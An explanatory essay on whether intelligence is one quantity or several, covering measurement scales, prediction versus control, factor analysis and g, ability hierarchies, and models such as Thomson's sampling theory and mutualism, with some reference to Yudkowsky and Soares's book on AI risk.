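# Is General Intelligence One Quantity or Several? Measurement, Prediction and Control in Humans and Machines

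## What "one intelligence or several" can mean

Intelligence usually means the mental abilities that people, animals and, more recently, machines use to learn, reason, solve problems and get things done. Psychologists have measured it for over a century, mostly by combining the results of several short tests into one score, the IQ. Computer scientists compare AI systems in a similar way, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In everyday speech, people compare more widely, calling one colleague brighter than another, a dog smarter than a sheep, and some future machine more intelligent than everyone alive. They talk as though intelligence were a scalar, a single number that places every mind on one line from less to more. Psychologists have long argued over whether it is. AI has revived the argument, because the claim that machines will "exceed human intelligence"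 is hard to interpret without knowing whether there is one thing to exceed.

The word "intelligence" refers to something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they note that over thirty years seventy-seven humans have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and no chimpanzee has. This comparison can't show whether intelligence is one quantity or several. Humans outdo chimpanzees at nearly everything, including chemistry, law, engine repair and novel-writing, and the gap would look the same whether it came from one ability or forty. The distinction becomes a problem when we compare minds that are good at different things.

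### Three claims that sound like one

"Intelligence is one thing" can be a statistical claim that one number summarises most of the differences between minds, a causal claim that one mechanism produces good performance everywhere, or an evaluative claim that one ranking puts all minds in order. Each can be true while the other two are false, as the decathlon, an athletics contest of ten events, illustrates.

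Decathlon rules convert every time and distance into points and add them up, which puts any group of athletes in a single order. Because this ranking comes from a points table written by a committee, it would exist even if results in sprinting and pole-vaulting were uncorrelated and the two events drew on no common physical abilities.

If a test of a thousand schoolchildren found that the fast runners mostly jump and throw far too, one number per child would summarise a good part of the results. That wouldn't show that a single mechanism produces athletic ability, because each event might depend on a different set of small, separate advantages, such as long legs, quick reflexes, a strong grip or a patient coach, with some overlap between the sets. It also wouldn't settle whether a sprinter who can't throw is a better athlete than a thrower who can't sprint.

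The causal claim can be true on its own. The heart supports performance in all ten events, so an athlete whose heart is failing does badly at every one. But if all the athletes had equally good hearts, the heart would explain none of the differences between them. Their results in the ten events might then be unrelated, and no ranking would follow.

People arguing about intelligence often give evidence for one of these claims and then assert another. The general factor, *g*, is a statistical variable that summarises what the tests in a battery share across a population. Its existence bears directly on the statistical claim, but inferring a mechanism in the brain or a ranking of all possible minds takes further argument.

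### Correlations and rankings

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two measurements go together across a group. Taller adults tend to weigh more, but there are many exceptions, so the correlation between height and weight is positive but well short of 1. If it were 1, everyone would fall on the same rising straight line on a graph of height against weight. A correlation describes a group, since one person has a height and a weight but no correlation between them. The same is true of *g*, which nobody could discover by examining only one person.

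Suitcases sorted by weight form a total order, since for any two of them, either one is heavier or they tie. Flats compared on both rent and commute form only a partial order. A flat that is cheaper and closer to work ranks above the other, but rent and commute alone don't determine whether a cheap, distant flat ranks above an expensive, close one. A house-hunter can rank them by putting rent first and using the commute only to break ties, or by putting a price on each minute of travel, though a different price can change the order. Minds with more than one ability are like the flats. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability compared and better on at least one. If neither dominates, ranking them requires someone to choose how much weight to give each ability.

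Strong correlations reduce the number of such awkward pairs, though less than one might expect. Take two tests whose scores jointly follow the bell curve, with correlation *r*. The chance that two people picked at random come out in opposite orders on the two tests is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Two uncorrelated tests rank half of all pairs of people in opposite orders. The share falls to a third at a correlation of 0.5, about a fifth at 0.8, and about one in seven at 0.9. So a single number can be a very good statistical summary of a population even when the tests rank many pairs of people in opposite orders.

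### How much a score can say

Even if a single ranking exists, the kind of number used to express it still matters. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by which changes to the numbers leave their information intact.

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so any relabelling that keeps the order keeps all the information. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, where equal gaps mean equal differences but the zero is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard warning that something at 60 °C is not twice as hot as something at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, so their ratio depends on the scale used. Length is a ratio scale. It has a true zero, so a plank twice as long as another in inches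 is also twice as long in centimetres.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, like the scale of mineral hardness, but added that they are meant to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence. Without a defined zero, ratios between scores are not meaningful, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not "twice as intelligent" as a person with an IQ of 70. The same caution applies to claims that a machine is ten times smarter than a human.

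Comparisons of averages can also depend on the choice of scale. Suppose Anna scores 1 and 9 on two tests and Ben scores 4 and 5, so Anna has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If the scores indicate only order, we can replace each with its square root without losing information. Anna then averages 2 and Ben about 2.12, so Ben has the higher average even though neither person's answers have changed. Stevens thought that averaging ordinal scores was strictly improper but often led to fruitful results, and that the error depended on how unequal the intervals were. Averages of well-built tests are probably more reliable than this example suggests, but showing that requires evidence about the intervals as well as arithmetic.

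### Prediction and control

Besides asking how many numbers are needed to describe intelligence, one can ask what jobs it does. Yudkowsky and Soares name "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world." *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of their book's supplement, explains why they define intelligence by its work and not its parts. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but all convert some other kind of energy into motion. Similarly, they count the stock market as a predictor of short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish as something that steers chessboards towards checkmate. These labels describe what each system produces, though neither works purely by prediction or purely by steering. Prices are accurate because traders get rich by correcting them, which is steering,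 and Stockfish chooses moves by looking ahead to the replies, which is at least close to prediction.

Prediction is assigning probabilities to what one will observe, including what would follow from an action. Control, or steering, is choosing actions that bring about a specified outcome. Here the word does not refer to human control over AI, as it often does in writing on AI safety.

Two drivers illustrate the difference. At eight in the morning, Ruth gives a 70 percent chance that the ring road will be at a standstill by half past, and a 90 percent chance that a car that takes the tunnel instead will be through in ten minutes. Over a year, the events she forecasts happen about as often as she says they will. Colin can't say whether the ring road will be jammed, but when he has a flight to catch he leaves early, watches the brake lights ahead, takes the right exit and gets to the airport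 on time. Ruth may well miss her plane, because she can know that the tunnel is clear and still hesitate until she has passed the turning.

Ruth's remark about the tunnel is a prediction, even though it concerns an action, because she says what would happen if somebody took the tunnel and leaves taking it to others. Prediction in this sense is a very broad capacity. A driver who could answer every such "what if" question would seem to have only one job left, which is to choose an option that leads to the airport. Most of the disagreement about control is over how much skill that choosing requires when a journey involves thousands of small choices and there is no time to ask about each.

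Everyday examples of steering can understate what it involves. *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems* (Matthan, 2025), a newspaper column on the book, gives the example of a person following directions from one place to another. But whoever wrote the directions had already worked out much of the route, so the follower's own steering only becomes visible when a road is closed and they have to find another way.

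An examiner also needs to know a person's goal to judge control, but not to judge prediction. The examiner can check Ruth's forecasts against the morning's traffic, but Colin's arrival at the airport counts as good control only if he meant to go there. His skill isn't limited to that destination, though. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, one can teach people to drive wherever they happen to be heading.

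*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, calls the book's definition of "intelligence" a sleight of hand that assumes the conclusion. The objection has some force against the book, whose argument depends on machines that pursue ends of their own. It has less force against the terms "prediction" and "control", because defining control leaves open whether a given machine has much of it and on whose behalf the machine uses it.

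Intelligence can also be divided in other ways. The essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing* divides it into learning and competence. We call children intelligent for what they can learn, and adults for what they can already do. This differs from the division into prediction and control, since a person can learn to do either. Prediction and control are two possible components of intelligence that theorists have defined unusually well, but there may be others.

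### The philosophers' version

A similar, older distinction is between epistemic rationality, which is how well beliefs fit the world, and instrumental rationality, which is how well actions serve one's goals. In *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, Stanovich (2018) borrows the psychologist Manktelow's summary of the two as what is true and what to do. He adds that actions serve goals only if they rest on beliefs that match the world. By that reasoning, Colin must have some facts right, whatever he says about the ring road.

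Epistemic and instrumental rationality correspond only loosely to prediction and control. A belief about what Napoleon ate on the morning of Waterloo can be well or badly founded even if no observation will ever test it, so epistemic rationality is wider than prediction. The difference between instrumental rationality and control matters more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person shows instrumental rationality insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. One of its examples is a woman who wants a gin and tonic, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, and intends to mix it with tonic and drink it. Her intention fits her desire and her belief, so in that sense she is rational. But control, as defined here, depends on the outcome, and she lacks it because she is about to drink petrol. Conversely, a driver who takes a wrong turning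 may reach the airport early by luck. One early arrival is therefore weak evidence of control, and a fair test needs many trips under varied conditions.

### Three ways to be separate

To call prediction and control "separate" is as ambiguous as to call intelligence "one."

Prediction and steering may be separable in definition, which means only that we can describe success at each without mentioning the other. Ruth and Colin pass that test easily, but it is a weak test, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim more than it shows. They grant that real AI systems have no clean prediction module and steering module, because good prediction takes planning. A physicist who wants better forecasts has to design an experiment, build it, and change the plan halfway through when the magnets turn out to be too weak. They also recall Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they were sour.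 His failure of control has distorted a prediction, and if he later turns down an easy chance at the same grapes, he is worse off for it.

They also cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. By their summary, it shows that any agent that pursues outcomes efficiently can be described by a set of probabilities and a utility function, which is a rule for how it trades outcomes off against each other. The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs and the utility function represents its wants. Colin's knack for arriving is neither, so the theorem doesn't establish it as a second skill alongside Ruth's.

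Two capacities may also be separable statistically, across individuals. If a thousand drivers were tested on forecasting and on reaching the airport, a correlation near 1 would mean that drivers who are good at one are good at the other, while a low correlation would mean that a driver's forecasting score is a poor guide to whether they will arrive. Stanovich makes a claim of this type about intelligence and rationality, which he finds correlated, but loosely enough that many intelligent people can still make foolish decisions. His "rationality" covers both true belief and good choice, so this finding is not by itself evidence about whether prediction and control are separable. The correlation can also depend on the group tested. Professional drivers can all reach the airport, so their arrival scores would barely vary, and a correlation that was clear in the general public could nearly vanish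 among them.

Finally, two capacities can dissociate, meaning that an injury, training or some other change alters one and leaves the other as it was. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* illustrates this for competence and learning with an adult who has anterograde amnesia and can't form lasting new memories. Such a person, it says, may keep great expertise and learn nothing more. That is slightly too strong, since these patients can often still learn new motor skills, but the gap between old competence and new learning is real. Stanovich borrows a thought experiment from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which everyone takes a pill and wakes with a slightly larger working memory. Both expect that people would keep making the same bad decisions, only faster. Nobody has run that experiment, so it illustrates dissociation but isn't evidence for it.

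Two abilities can correlate strongly across people and still be separable. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, yet a surgeon can lengthen one without changing the other. Similarly, a correlation of 0.95 between forecasting and arriving across drivers would not rule out training one without the other, or building a machine that had only one of them. A single dissociation can also mislead. If a concussion ruins a driver's forecasts but she still reaches the airport, forecasting may have been the harder task, and so the first to suffer when a single shared ability declined. The case for two capacities becomes much stronger if another driver, after a different injury, forecasts as well as ever but can no longer find the airport.

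## How factor analysis turns test scores into one number

The claim that one number summarises most of the differences in people's mental abilities rests on factor analysis, a method that describes many correlated measurements with a few unobserved variables. The English psychologist Charles Spearman published an early form of it in 1904, using data from a few dozen schoolchildren. At a preparatory school, he ranked boys by examination results in four subjects, by musical talent, and by the smallest difference in pitch they could hear. He then correlated each ranking with the others.

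All fifteen correlations were positive. The highest was 0.83, between Classics and French, and even Classics and pitch discrimination, which have no obvious content in common, correlated at 0.66. When people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. They have since found it in many other test batteries.

Spearman also noticed that when the activities are listed in the order Classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch, music, the correlations shrink almost steadily along each row of the table. Musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with a good ear for pitch (0.40). To explain the pattern, he proposed that every activity draws on one common function, some more heavily than others, and also on something specific to that activity.

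His samples were very small, and the correlations with pitch come from only the 22 boys who took music lessons. When he corrected for measurement error, he twice got a correlation slightly above 1 between "general intelligence" and general sensory discrimination. No true correlation can exceed 1, but he averaged these figures with other estimates and concluded that the two were the same thing. He tested too few children to support that conclusion. The pattern in his table is more reliable because he computed it from the uncorrected figures.

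### The one-factor model

To write Spearman's idea as an equation, first convert every test result into a standard score, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 across the group. A person's score on test *i* is then

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + s_i$$

Here *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, and $\lambda_i$ is the test's factor loading, which is the same for everyone. The specific part, $s_i$, includes whatever only that test requires and measurement error. The model assumes that specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another.

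Because *g* is then the only thing two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. A share $\lambda_i^2$ of each test's variance (the squared spread of its scores) comes from *g*, and the remaining $1-\lambda_i^2$ comes from the specific part.

Suppose a battery has four tests with these loadings: vocabulary 0.8, number series 0.7, mental arithmetic 0.6, and repeating strings of digits 0.5. Multiplying the two loadings for each pair of tests gives all six correlations.

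| | Vocabulary | Series | Arithmetic | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| **Series** | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| **Arithmetic** | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| **Digits** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

A psychologist has to work in the other direction, since real data contain the correlations but not the loadings. Three tests are enough to recover them. The squared loading of vocabulary, for instance, is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. But with three positive correlations one can nearly always find three loadings that reproduce them, so a good fit means little. The fourth test makes it possible to check the model. One can split four tests into two pairs in three ways, and for each split multiply the two correlations within the pairs:

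- vocabulary–series and arithmetic–digits: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- vocabulary–arithmetic and series–digits: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- vocabulary–digits and series–arithmetic: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs in each split gives three tetrad products. Under the one-factor model these must be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. For the four school subjects in Spearman's table they are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is close to equal. Equal tetrad products show that one variable is enough to reproduce the correlations, but not that the variable corresponds to a single cause.

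### Why the same battery yields 43.5 percent and 57 percent

In the example, *g* accounts for 43.5 percent of the variance, which is the average of the squared loadings, (0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.25) / 4. Many reports instead give the share for the first principal component, the weighted sum of the test scores with the largest possible variance when the squared weights add up to 1. For the same four tests, that share is about 57 percent.

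The difference arises because the component is a sum of whole scores, so it includes some of each test's specific part, including measurement error, while the factor includes only what the tests share. If four tests are completely uncorrelated, the general factor accounts for 0 percent of their variance, but the first principal component still accounts for 25 percent, because each test makes up a quarter of the total variance.

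Component loadings are too high for the same reason, and the weakest tests gain most:

| Test | Factor loading | Component loading |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Series | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Digits | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The gap narrows with more tests. In a battery of forty tests, ten at each of these loadings, the component's share would be about 45 percent, close to the factor's 43.5. This is one reason researchers treat the two as interchangeable. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, for example, recommends "the first unrotated principal component or factor" as a measure of general intelligence. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, cites a survey of articles from 1994 to 2006 in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses used the first principal component as *g*. Published ranges also fail to separate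 the two. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60 percent as the typical share for the first principal component in human batteries, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives the same range for the *g* factor, although both can't be right for a short battery.

If one adds up the four standard scores in the example, *g* accounts for an even higher share of the variance in the total, 75 percent, because the specific parts partly cancel while the contributions of *g* accumulate. *How well is psychometric g indexed by global composites?* (Reynolds, Floyd and Niileksela, 2013) found 82 to 83 percent for the total scores of three popular intelligence tests. An IQ is a total score of this kind, and *IQs are very strong but imperfect indicators of psychometric g* (Farmer, Floyd and colleagues, 2014) found that six IQ scores had *g* loadings of 0.88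 to 0.95. So a person's IQ can be a good estimate of their *g* even though *g* accounts for less than half the variance in the separate tests.

*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) gives one of the fullest sets of figures for those separate tests, based on 42 tests taken by 436 adults. It suggests that *g* accounts for "perhaps half" of the variability in mental ability. The squares of the 42 tests' loadings on *g* average 38 percent.

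### Abilities between *g* and the tests

Spearman had already found that one factor isn't always enough. He compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, and after his correction for error, the element common to the Latin pair correlated with the element common to the French pair at 0.86 instead of 1. Each pair shared something the other lacked. Later psychologists called this a group factor, because it belongs to some tests in a battery but not all.

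In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a theory with group factors but no *g*. He described people by separate "primary mental abilities", such as verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory. He could leave out *g* because different sets of factors can reproduce the same correlations equally well. But the primary abilities turned out to correlate with one another, so applying factor analysis to them can recover a general factor at a higher level.

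Raymond Cattell proposed two broad abilities, fluid and crystallised. *More than “just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes fluid ability as the capacity for abstract reasoning and problem-solving that depends relatively little on existing knowledge. Crystallised ability is a person's store of knowledge, much of it acquired through their culture, and their skill in applying it. Finding the rule behind an unfamiliar sequence of shapes uses mostly fluid ability, while defining "usury" uses mostly crystallised ability. Cattell and his student John Horn used the theory to argue against a single general intelligence. According to Johnson and Bouchard (2005), they did so mainly because they expected each test battery to produce a different *g*.

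In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets and proposed a model of abilities with three levels. Many narrow abilities are at the bottom, a handful of broad ones such as fluid reasoning, crystallised ability and processing speed are in the middle, and *g* is at the top. Researchers later merged Carroll's model with the work of Cattell and Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which has about ten broad abilities and more than seventy narrow ones. Publishers now design many commercial tests around it.

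The general factor at the top of this structure has better support than the broad abilities in the middle. Major cites an analysis which found that commercial tests claim to measure far more factors than they used to, without a matching increase in subtests. The analysis also found that stricter statistical rules yield fewer factors than the developers report. *Exploratory and hierarchical factor analysis of the WJ-IV Cognitive at school age* looked for the seven broad abilities that one leading battery is meant to measure. The results only partly matched the publisher's structure, and the general factor dominated.

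Which ability is closest to *g* depends on whether one compares broad abilities or single tests. Sarraf and colleagues describe the puzzle that fluid ability is often statistically indistinguishable from *g*, yet the single tests with the highest *g* loadings tend to measure crystallised ability. In the data from Johnson and colleagues, three vocabulary tests loaded between 0.81 and 0.82, while Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test reputed to be the purest measure of *g*, loaded 0.67. This can happen because a test's *g* loading is the product of two other loadings, that of the broad ability on *g* and that of the test on the broad ability. With made-up but plausible numbers, a fluid test might load 1.0 × 0.67 = 0.67 on *g*, and a vocabulary test 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Vocabulary would then be the better single measure of *g*, even though its broad ability is further from *g*.

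A hierarchy like Carroll's contains both one general quantity and several more specific ones, so it can't settle whether intelligence is one thing. It does show how much a single number leaves out. Two people with the same *g* can differ widely in memory or spatial ability, and Johnson and colleagues warn against treating what lies outside *g* as noise, since tests can measure much of it about as reliably as *g* itself.

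### How well *g* holds up across tests

If every battery had its own *g*, as Horn objected, the number would be a by-product of whichever tests someone chose. Johnson and colleagues tested this with three batteries designed by different people with different ideas about intelligence. They extracted a *g* from each, and the correlations between the three were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

Johnson and colleagues point out that a theorem Wilks proved in 1938 implies that two weighted sums of the same positively correlated tests will correlate close to 1 when there are many tests and all the weights are positive. Earlier studies had compared different methods of extracting *g* from the same tests, so the methods were almost mathematically certain to agree near-perfectly. The comparison of three batteries is better evidence because each battery contained different tests.

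Later results are slightly less consistent. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen, and found correlations of at least 0.95 between the batteries' *g* factors, except where one of the batteries was the Cattell Culture Fair Test. That test consists of four very similar reasoning tasks, and its lowest correlation with another battery was 0.77. Among children's intelligence tests, Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) found three correlations above 0.95 and two others of 0.89 and 0.92. Any broad sample of the tests psychologists use seems to give nearly the same *g*, but a narrow sample may not. These correlations don't show whether the tests cover everything worth calling intelligence, because batteries can give the same *g* even if they all omit some ability.

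### What *g* predicts

School results have the strongest link to *g*. In *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between *g* at age 11 and a general factor of examination results at 16. Both variables were factors with measurement error removed, so the correlation between children's actual test scores and grades would be lower.

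The figures for work are smaller and more disputed. Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998) put the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, while Sackett and colleagues' *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) put it at 0.31. Much of the disagreement is about how to correct for the fact that employers can rate only the people they hired. Those people's test scores may vary less than the scores of all applicants, and this narrower range shrinks the correlation. Researchers scale it back up to compensate, and Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier work had scaled it up too far. Differences in ability would account for 26 percent of the variance in job performance on the older estimate and about 10 percent on the newer one (the squares of the two correlations).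 The correlation with income is lower still, at about 0.2 in Strenze's *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2007), a review of longitudinal studies.

These are substantial correlations by the standards of psychology, and they mean that *g* is more than a curiosity of test-taking.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But when a typist speeds up, she makes more mistakes. A correlation across people can therefore have the opposite sign from the correlation within each person, and the one-factor model doesn't rule this out for mental tests. The model describes how people differ from one another, so a loading of 0.8 for a vocabulary test doesn't mean that 80 percent of somebody's vocabulary, or 64 percent (the loading squared), comes from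 a general-purpose part of their mind.

In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) studied how scores vary within each person. They had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do the same nine tasks on about 100 days over six months. The tasks tested working memory (holding and manipulating information for a few seconds), memory for lists and pairs, and speed of comparison. They calculated a separate correlation table for each participant, showing which scores rose and fell together from day to day.

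The personal tables differed considerably from one another and from the table across people, and *g* was much weaker in them. The speed factor's loading on *g* was 0.27 across people. In the average day-to-day data, it was −0.06, or practically zero, once the researchers had removed long-term trends such as improvement with practice. They also used the correlations across people to predict a person's score on one task from the same day's scores on the other eight. With the trends removed, for almost all the tasks these predictions were no better than guessing the person's usual score.

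Someone who compares strings of digits faster than usual on a given day doesn't necessarily remember better than usual that day. This is good evidence against reading *g* as a level that rises and falls within a person and takes every ability with it. It is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism, because a mechanism that stays the same from day to day could help with every task without making a person's scores rise and fall together. Schmiedek and colleagues give the example of gene variants, which differ between people but don't change within one person.

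### High scorers

Spearman suspected that *g* matters less among the most able, an idea known as his law of diminishing returns. menghu, in *The g Factor*, an online digest of Arthur Jensen's 1998 book of that name, reports that in the upper half of the ability range, *g* accounts for a smaller share of the variance in test scores, and group factors and single tests account for a larger share. If so, people with high scores have more uneven profiles, and one number summarizes their abilities less well than it does everyone else's.

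The effect is hard to measure. If a vocabulary test is too easy, many able people get nearly everything right. Their scores bunch together at the top, which shrinks their correlations with other tests and makes *g* appear weaker although nothing about the people has changed. A test that is too hard does the same to the least able and can hide a real effect. Selecting people with high or low total scores also lowers the correlations within the selected group. Jensen's claim is plausible but not settled, and it isn't evidence about minds whose abilities lie beyond the range the tests cover.

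### Taking the number to a new population

Before comparing the *g* of two groups, a researcher has to know that the tests measure the same thing in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. To state it, one adds a starting level $\tau_i$ to the equation, which is the score that a person with a *g* of zero would get on average:

$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\, g + s_i$$

Comparing groups' average *g* requires each test to have the same loading and the same starting level in every group. Two people with equal *g* then have the same expected scores, whichever group they belong to. Suppose an arithmetic test uses English word problems, and one of two equally able people began learning English last year. She will probably score lower. The test's starting level is lower for recent learners of English, and a researcher who overlooks this will mistake a difference in English for a difference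 in *g*.

The choice between factors and components can make such mistakes more likely. Major describes a comparison of immigrants and non-immigrants in which the gap between the groups seemed larger on tests with higher *g* loadings, as if the groups differed in *g*. The gap was actually in crystallised ability, and the researchers traced the mistake to using a single factor or component as *g*, which gives too much weight to crystallised tests.

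Invariance can fail even when the people and the tests stay the same. In the study by Schmiedek and colleagues, the working-memory factor's correlation with reasoning on a separate intelligence test was between 0.82 and 0.96 before the hundred days of practice, depending on how fast the tasks ran, and between 0.50 and 0.68 afterwards. The participants had probably learned tricks for those particular tasks, so a high score had become a poorer sign of reasoning ability.

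Among the 436 adults whom Johnson and colleagues tested, a test of fractions, decimals and square roots had a *g* loading of 0.75, and one of the vocabulary tests had a loading of 0.82. Under a one-factor model, scores on the two tests should correlate at about 0.6, so a person who does well on the arithmetic probably knows a lot of words. A pocket calculator programmed for the same arithmetic would get full marks but know no words. The loadings came from comparing people with other people, so finding a general factor for machines would require testing many machines and computing the correlations again.

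## What could make human test scores rise and fall together

The one-factor model describes the correlations between tests but doesn't explain them. Psychologists have proposed four main mechanisms. Test scores might depend on a single cause, on random samples of many small elements, on abilities that help each other grow, or on a few shared processes that limit many kinds of performance. All four produce positive correlations, so researchers can't distinguish them from the correlations alone. They differ more in what should happen to a person's other abilities when one improves or fails.

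### A single cause

Spearman suggested that people differ in their supply of "mental energy", which every test uses. Jensen proposed instead that *g* reflects a property of all mental operations, such as their speed, and is not itself a mental process like memory or learning. Similarly, a slow processor delays both a computer's spreadsheet and its chess program, though they do different jobs. On Jensen's account, test scores could rise and fall together even if people use different skills to define "usury" and to rotate a shape in their heads.

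If there is a single cause, researchers should eventually find something in the brain that varies between people roughly as *g* does. So far they have found many weak correlates. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019), Cox and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between total brain volume and *g* in about 29,000 adults, so volume accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in *g*. In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), Kovacs and Conway put the share for the condition of the white matter, the wiring that connects brain regions, at 10 percent. Deary, Cox and Ritchie replied in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (2016) that adding other brain measures raises the share to 20 percent, at least in older people. They expect better tools to raise it further.

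The genetic evidence is similarly scattered. Deary, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Those Evenings of the Brain*, report that hundreds of genetic variants are associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect. Together they predict 3 to 4 percent of the variance in a new sample, sometimes slightly more. Intelligence could still be one quantity, because height is one quantity and geneticists have associated 12,111 common variants with it. Deary, Cox and Ritchie suggest that *g* could similarly be the joint product of many unrelated biological influences and still act as a common cause of test scores. But nobody has found a way to measure *g* in one person as directly as a tape measures height.

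### Many small elements

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general cause. His argument assumes only that the mind has many small, independent elements, which he later called bonds, and that each test uses a random selection of them.

Say there are *N* elements, and that people's levels on each one vary independently with a variance of 1. One test uses a fraction *p* of the elements, another uses a fraction *q*, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on the elements used. The variances of the two tests are then *pN* and *qN*. Any given element has a chance of *pq* of contributing to both tests, so they share about *pqN* elements, and only those make the scores go together. The correlation is therefore about

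$$r = \frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \cdot qN}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

With 1,000 elements, *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6, the tests use 400 and 600 elements and share about 240. Their correlation is 240 divided by the square root of 400 × 600, or 0.49.

Since $\sqrt{pq}$ is $\sqrt{p} \times \sqrt{q}$, the correlation is the product of two loadings, 0.63 and 0.77, as in the one-factor model. A battery of such tests would fit a single factor, *g*, perfectly. That *g* would match the sum of all 1,000 elements, because a test's correlation with this sum is also $\sqrt{p}$. Thomson wrote that "the tests are part of g, not g part of the tests", in a passage that Deary, Cox and Ritchie quote.

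*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises three objections to Thomson's account from critics including Jensen. First, the account says a test's loading depends on how many elements it uses, yet some very narrow tests have high loadings. Second, repeating digits forwards and backwards look like nearly the same task but correlate only modestly, while some tests with little in common correlate strongly. Third, brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest, but if tests sample at random from a shared pool of elements, damage to that pool should weaken every ability slightly.

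These objections count against random sampling, but they are weaker against a version in which the elements form clusters. Damage to one cluster would then impair performance on some tests much more than on others. Thomson later wrote of "pools" and "clusters" of bonds. But a theory with freely chosen clusters can fit almost any table of correlations.

Thomson thought *g* was one possible explanation among others, and never claimed to have disproved it. He ended his obituary of Spearman by saying that there probably was a general factor. Cyril Burt, another British psychologist, doubted that the two theories disagreed. He compared them to two descriptions of the same bushel of wheat, one calling it corn and the other counting the grains. Deary, Cox and Ritchie agree with Burt, and think that no one can yet use statistics or biology to decide between Spearman's theory and Thomson's.

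### Abilities that help each other grow

A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which may improve her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her to work out what new words mean. The theory of mutualism explains the positive manifold by many such exchanges during development. Van der Maas and colleagues took the mathematics from ecology, where biologists use similar equations for species that share a lake:

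$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_j\,x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's current level on ability *i*, and the left-hand side is how fast it is growing. $a_i$ is the growth rate, and $K_i$ is the limit the ability would reach by itself, for instance because of the size of the relevant part of the brain. The first term makes the ability grow quickly and then level off at $K_i$. The second term adds help from the other abilities, where $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability *j* helps ability *i*.

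Growth stops when the right-hand side equals zero. Rearranging gives the adult level:

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities and drew every limit independently, so a person's limit for memory did not predict their limit for language. When the abilities did not boost one another, their adult levels were uncorrelated. When every $M_{ij}$ was set to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well.

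One can check this by hand. With sixteen abilities and help of 0.05, the formula for the adult level becomes

$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,(K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_{16})}{1.05}$$

The sum in brackets is the same for all of a person's abilities, which makes the abilities correlate at 0.51. One simulated person can have a high sum because her limits for memory are exceptionally high, and another can have the same sum because none of her limits is low. No single variable in the model causes both to do well.

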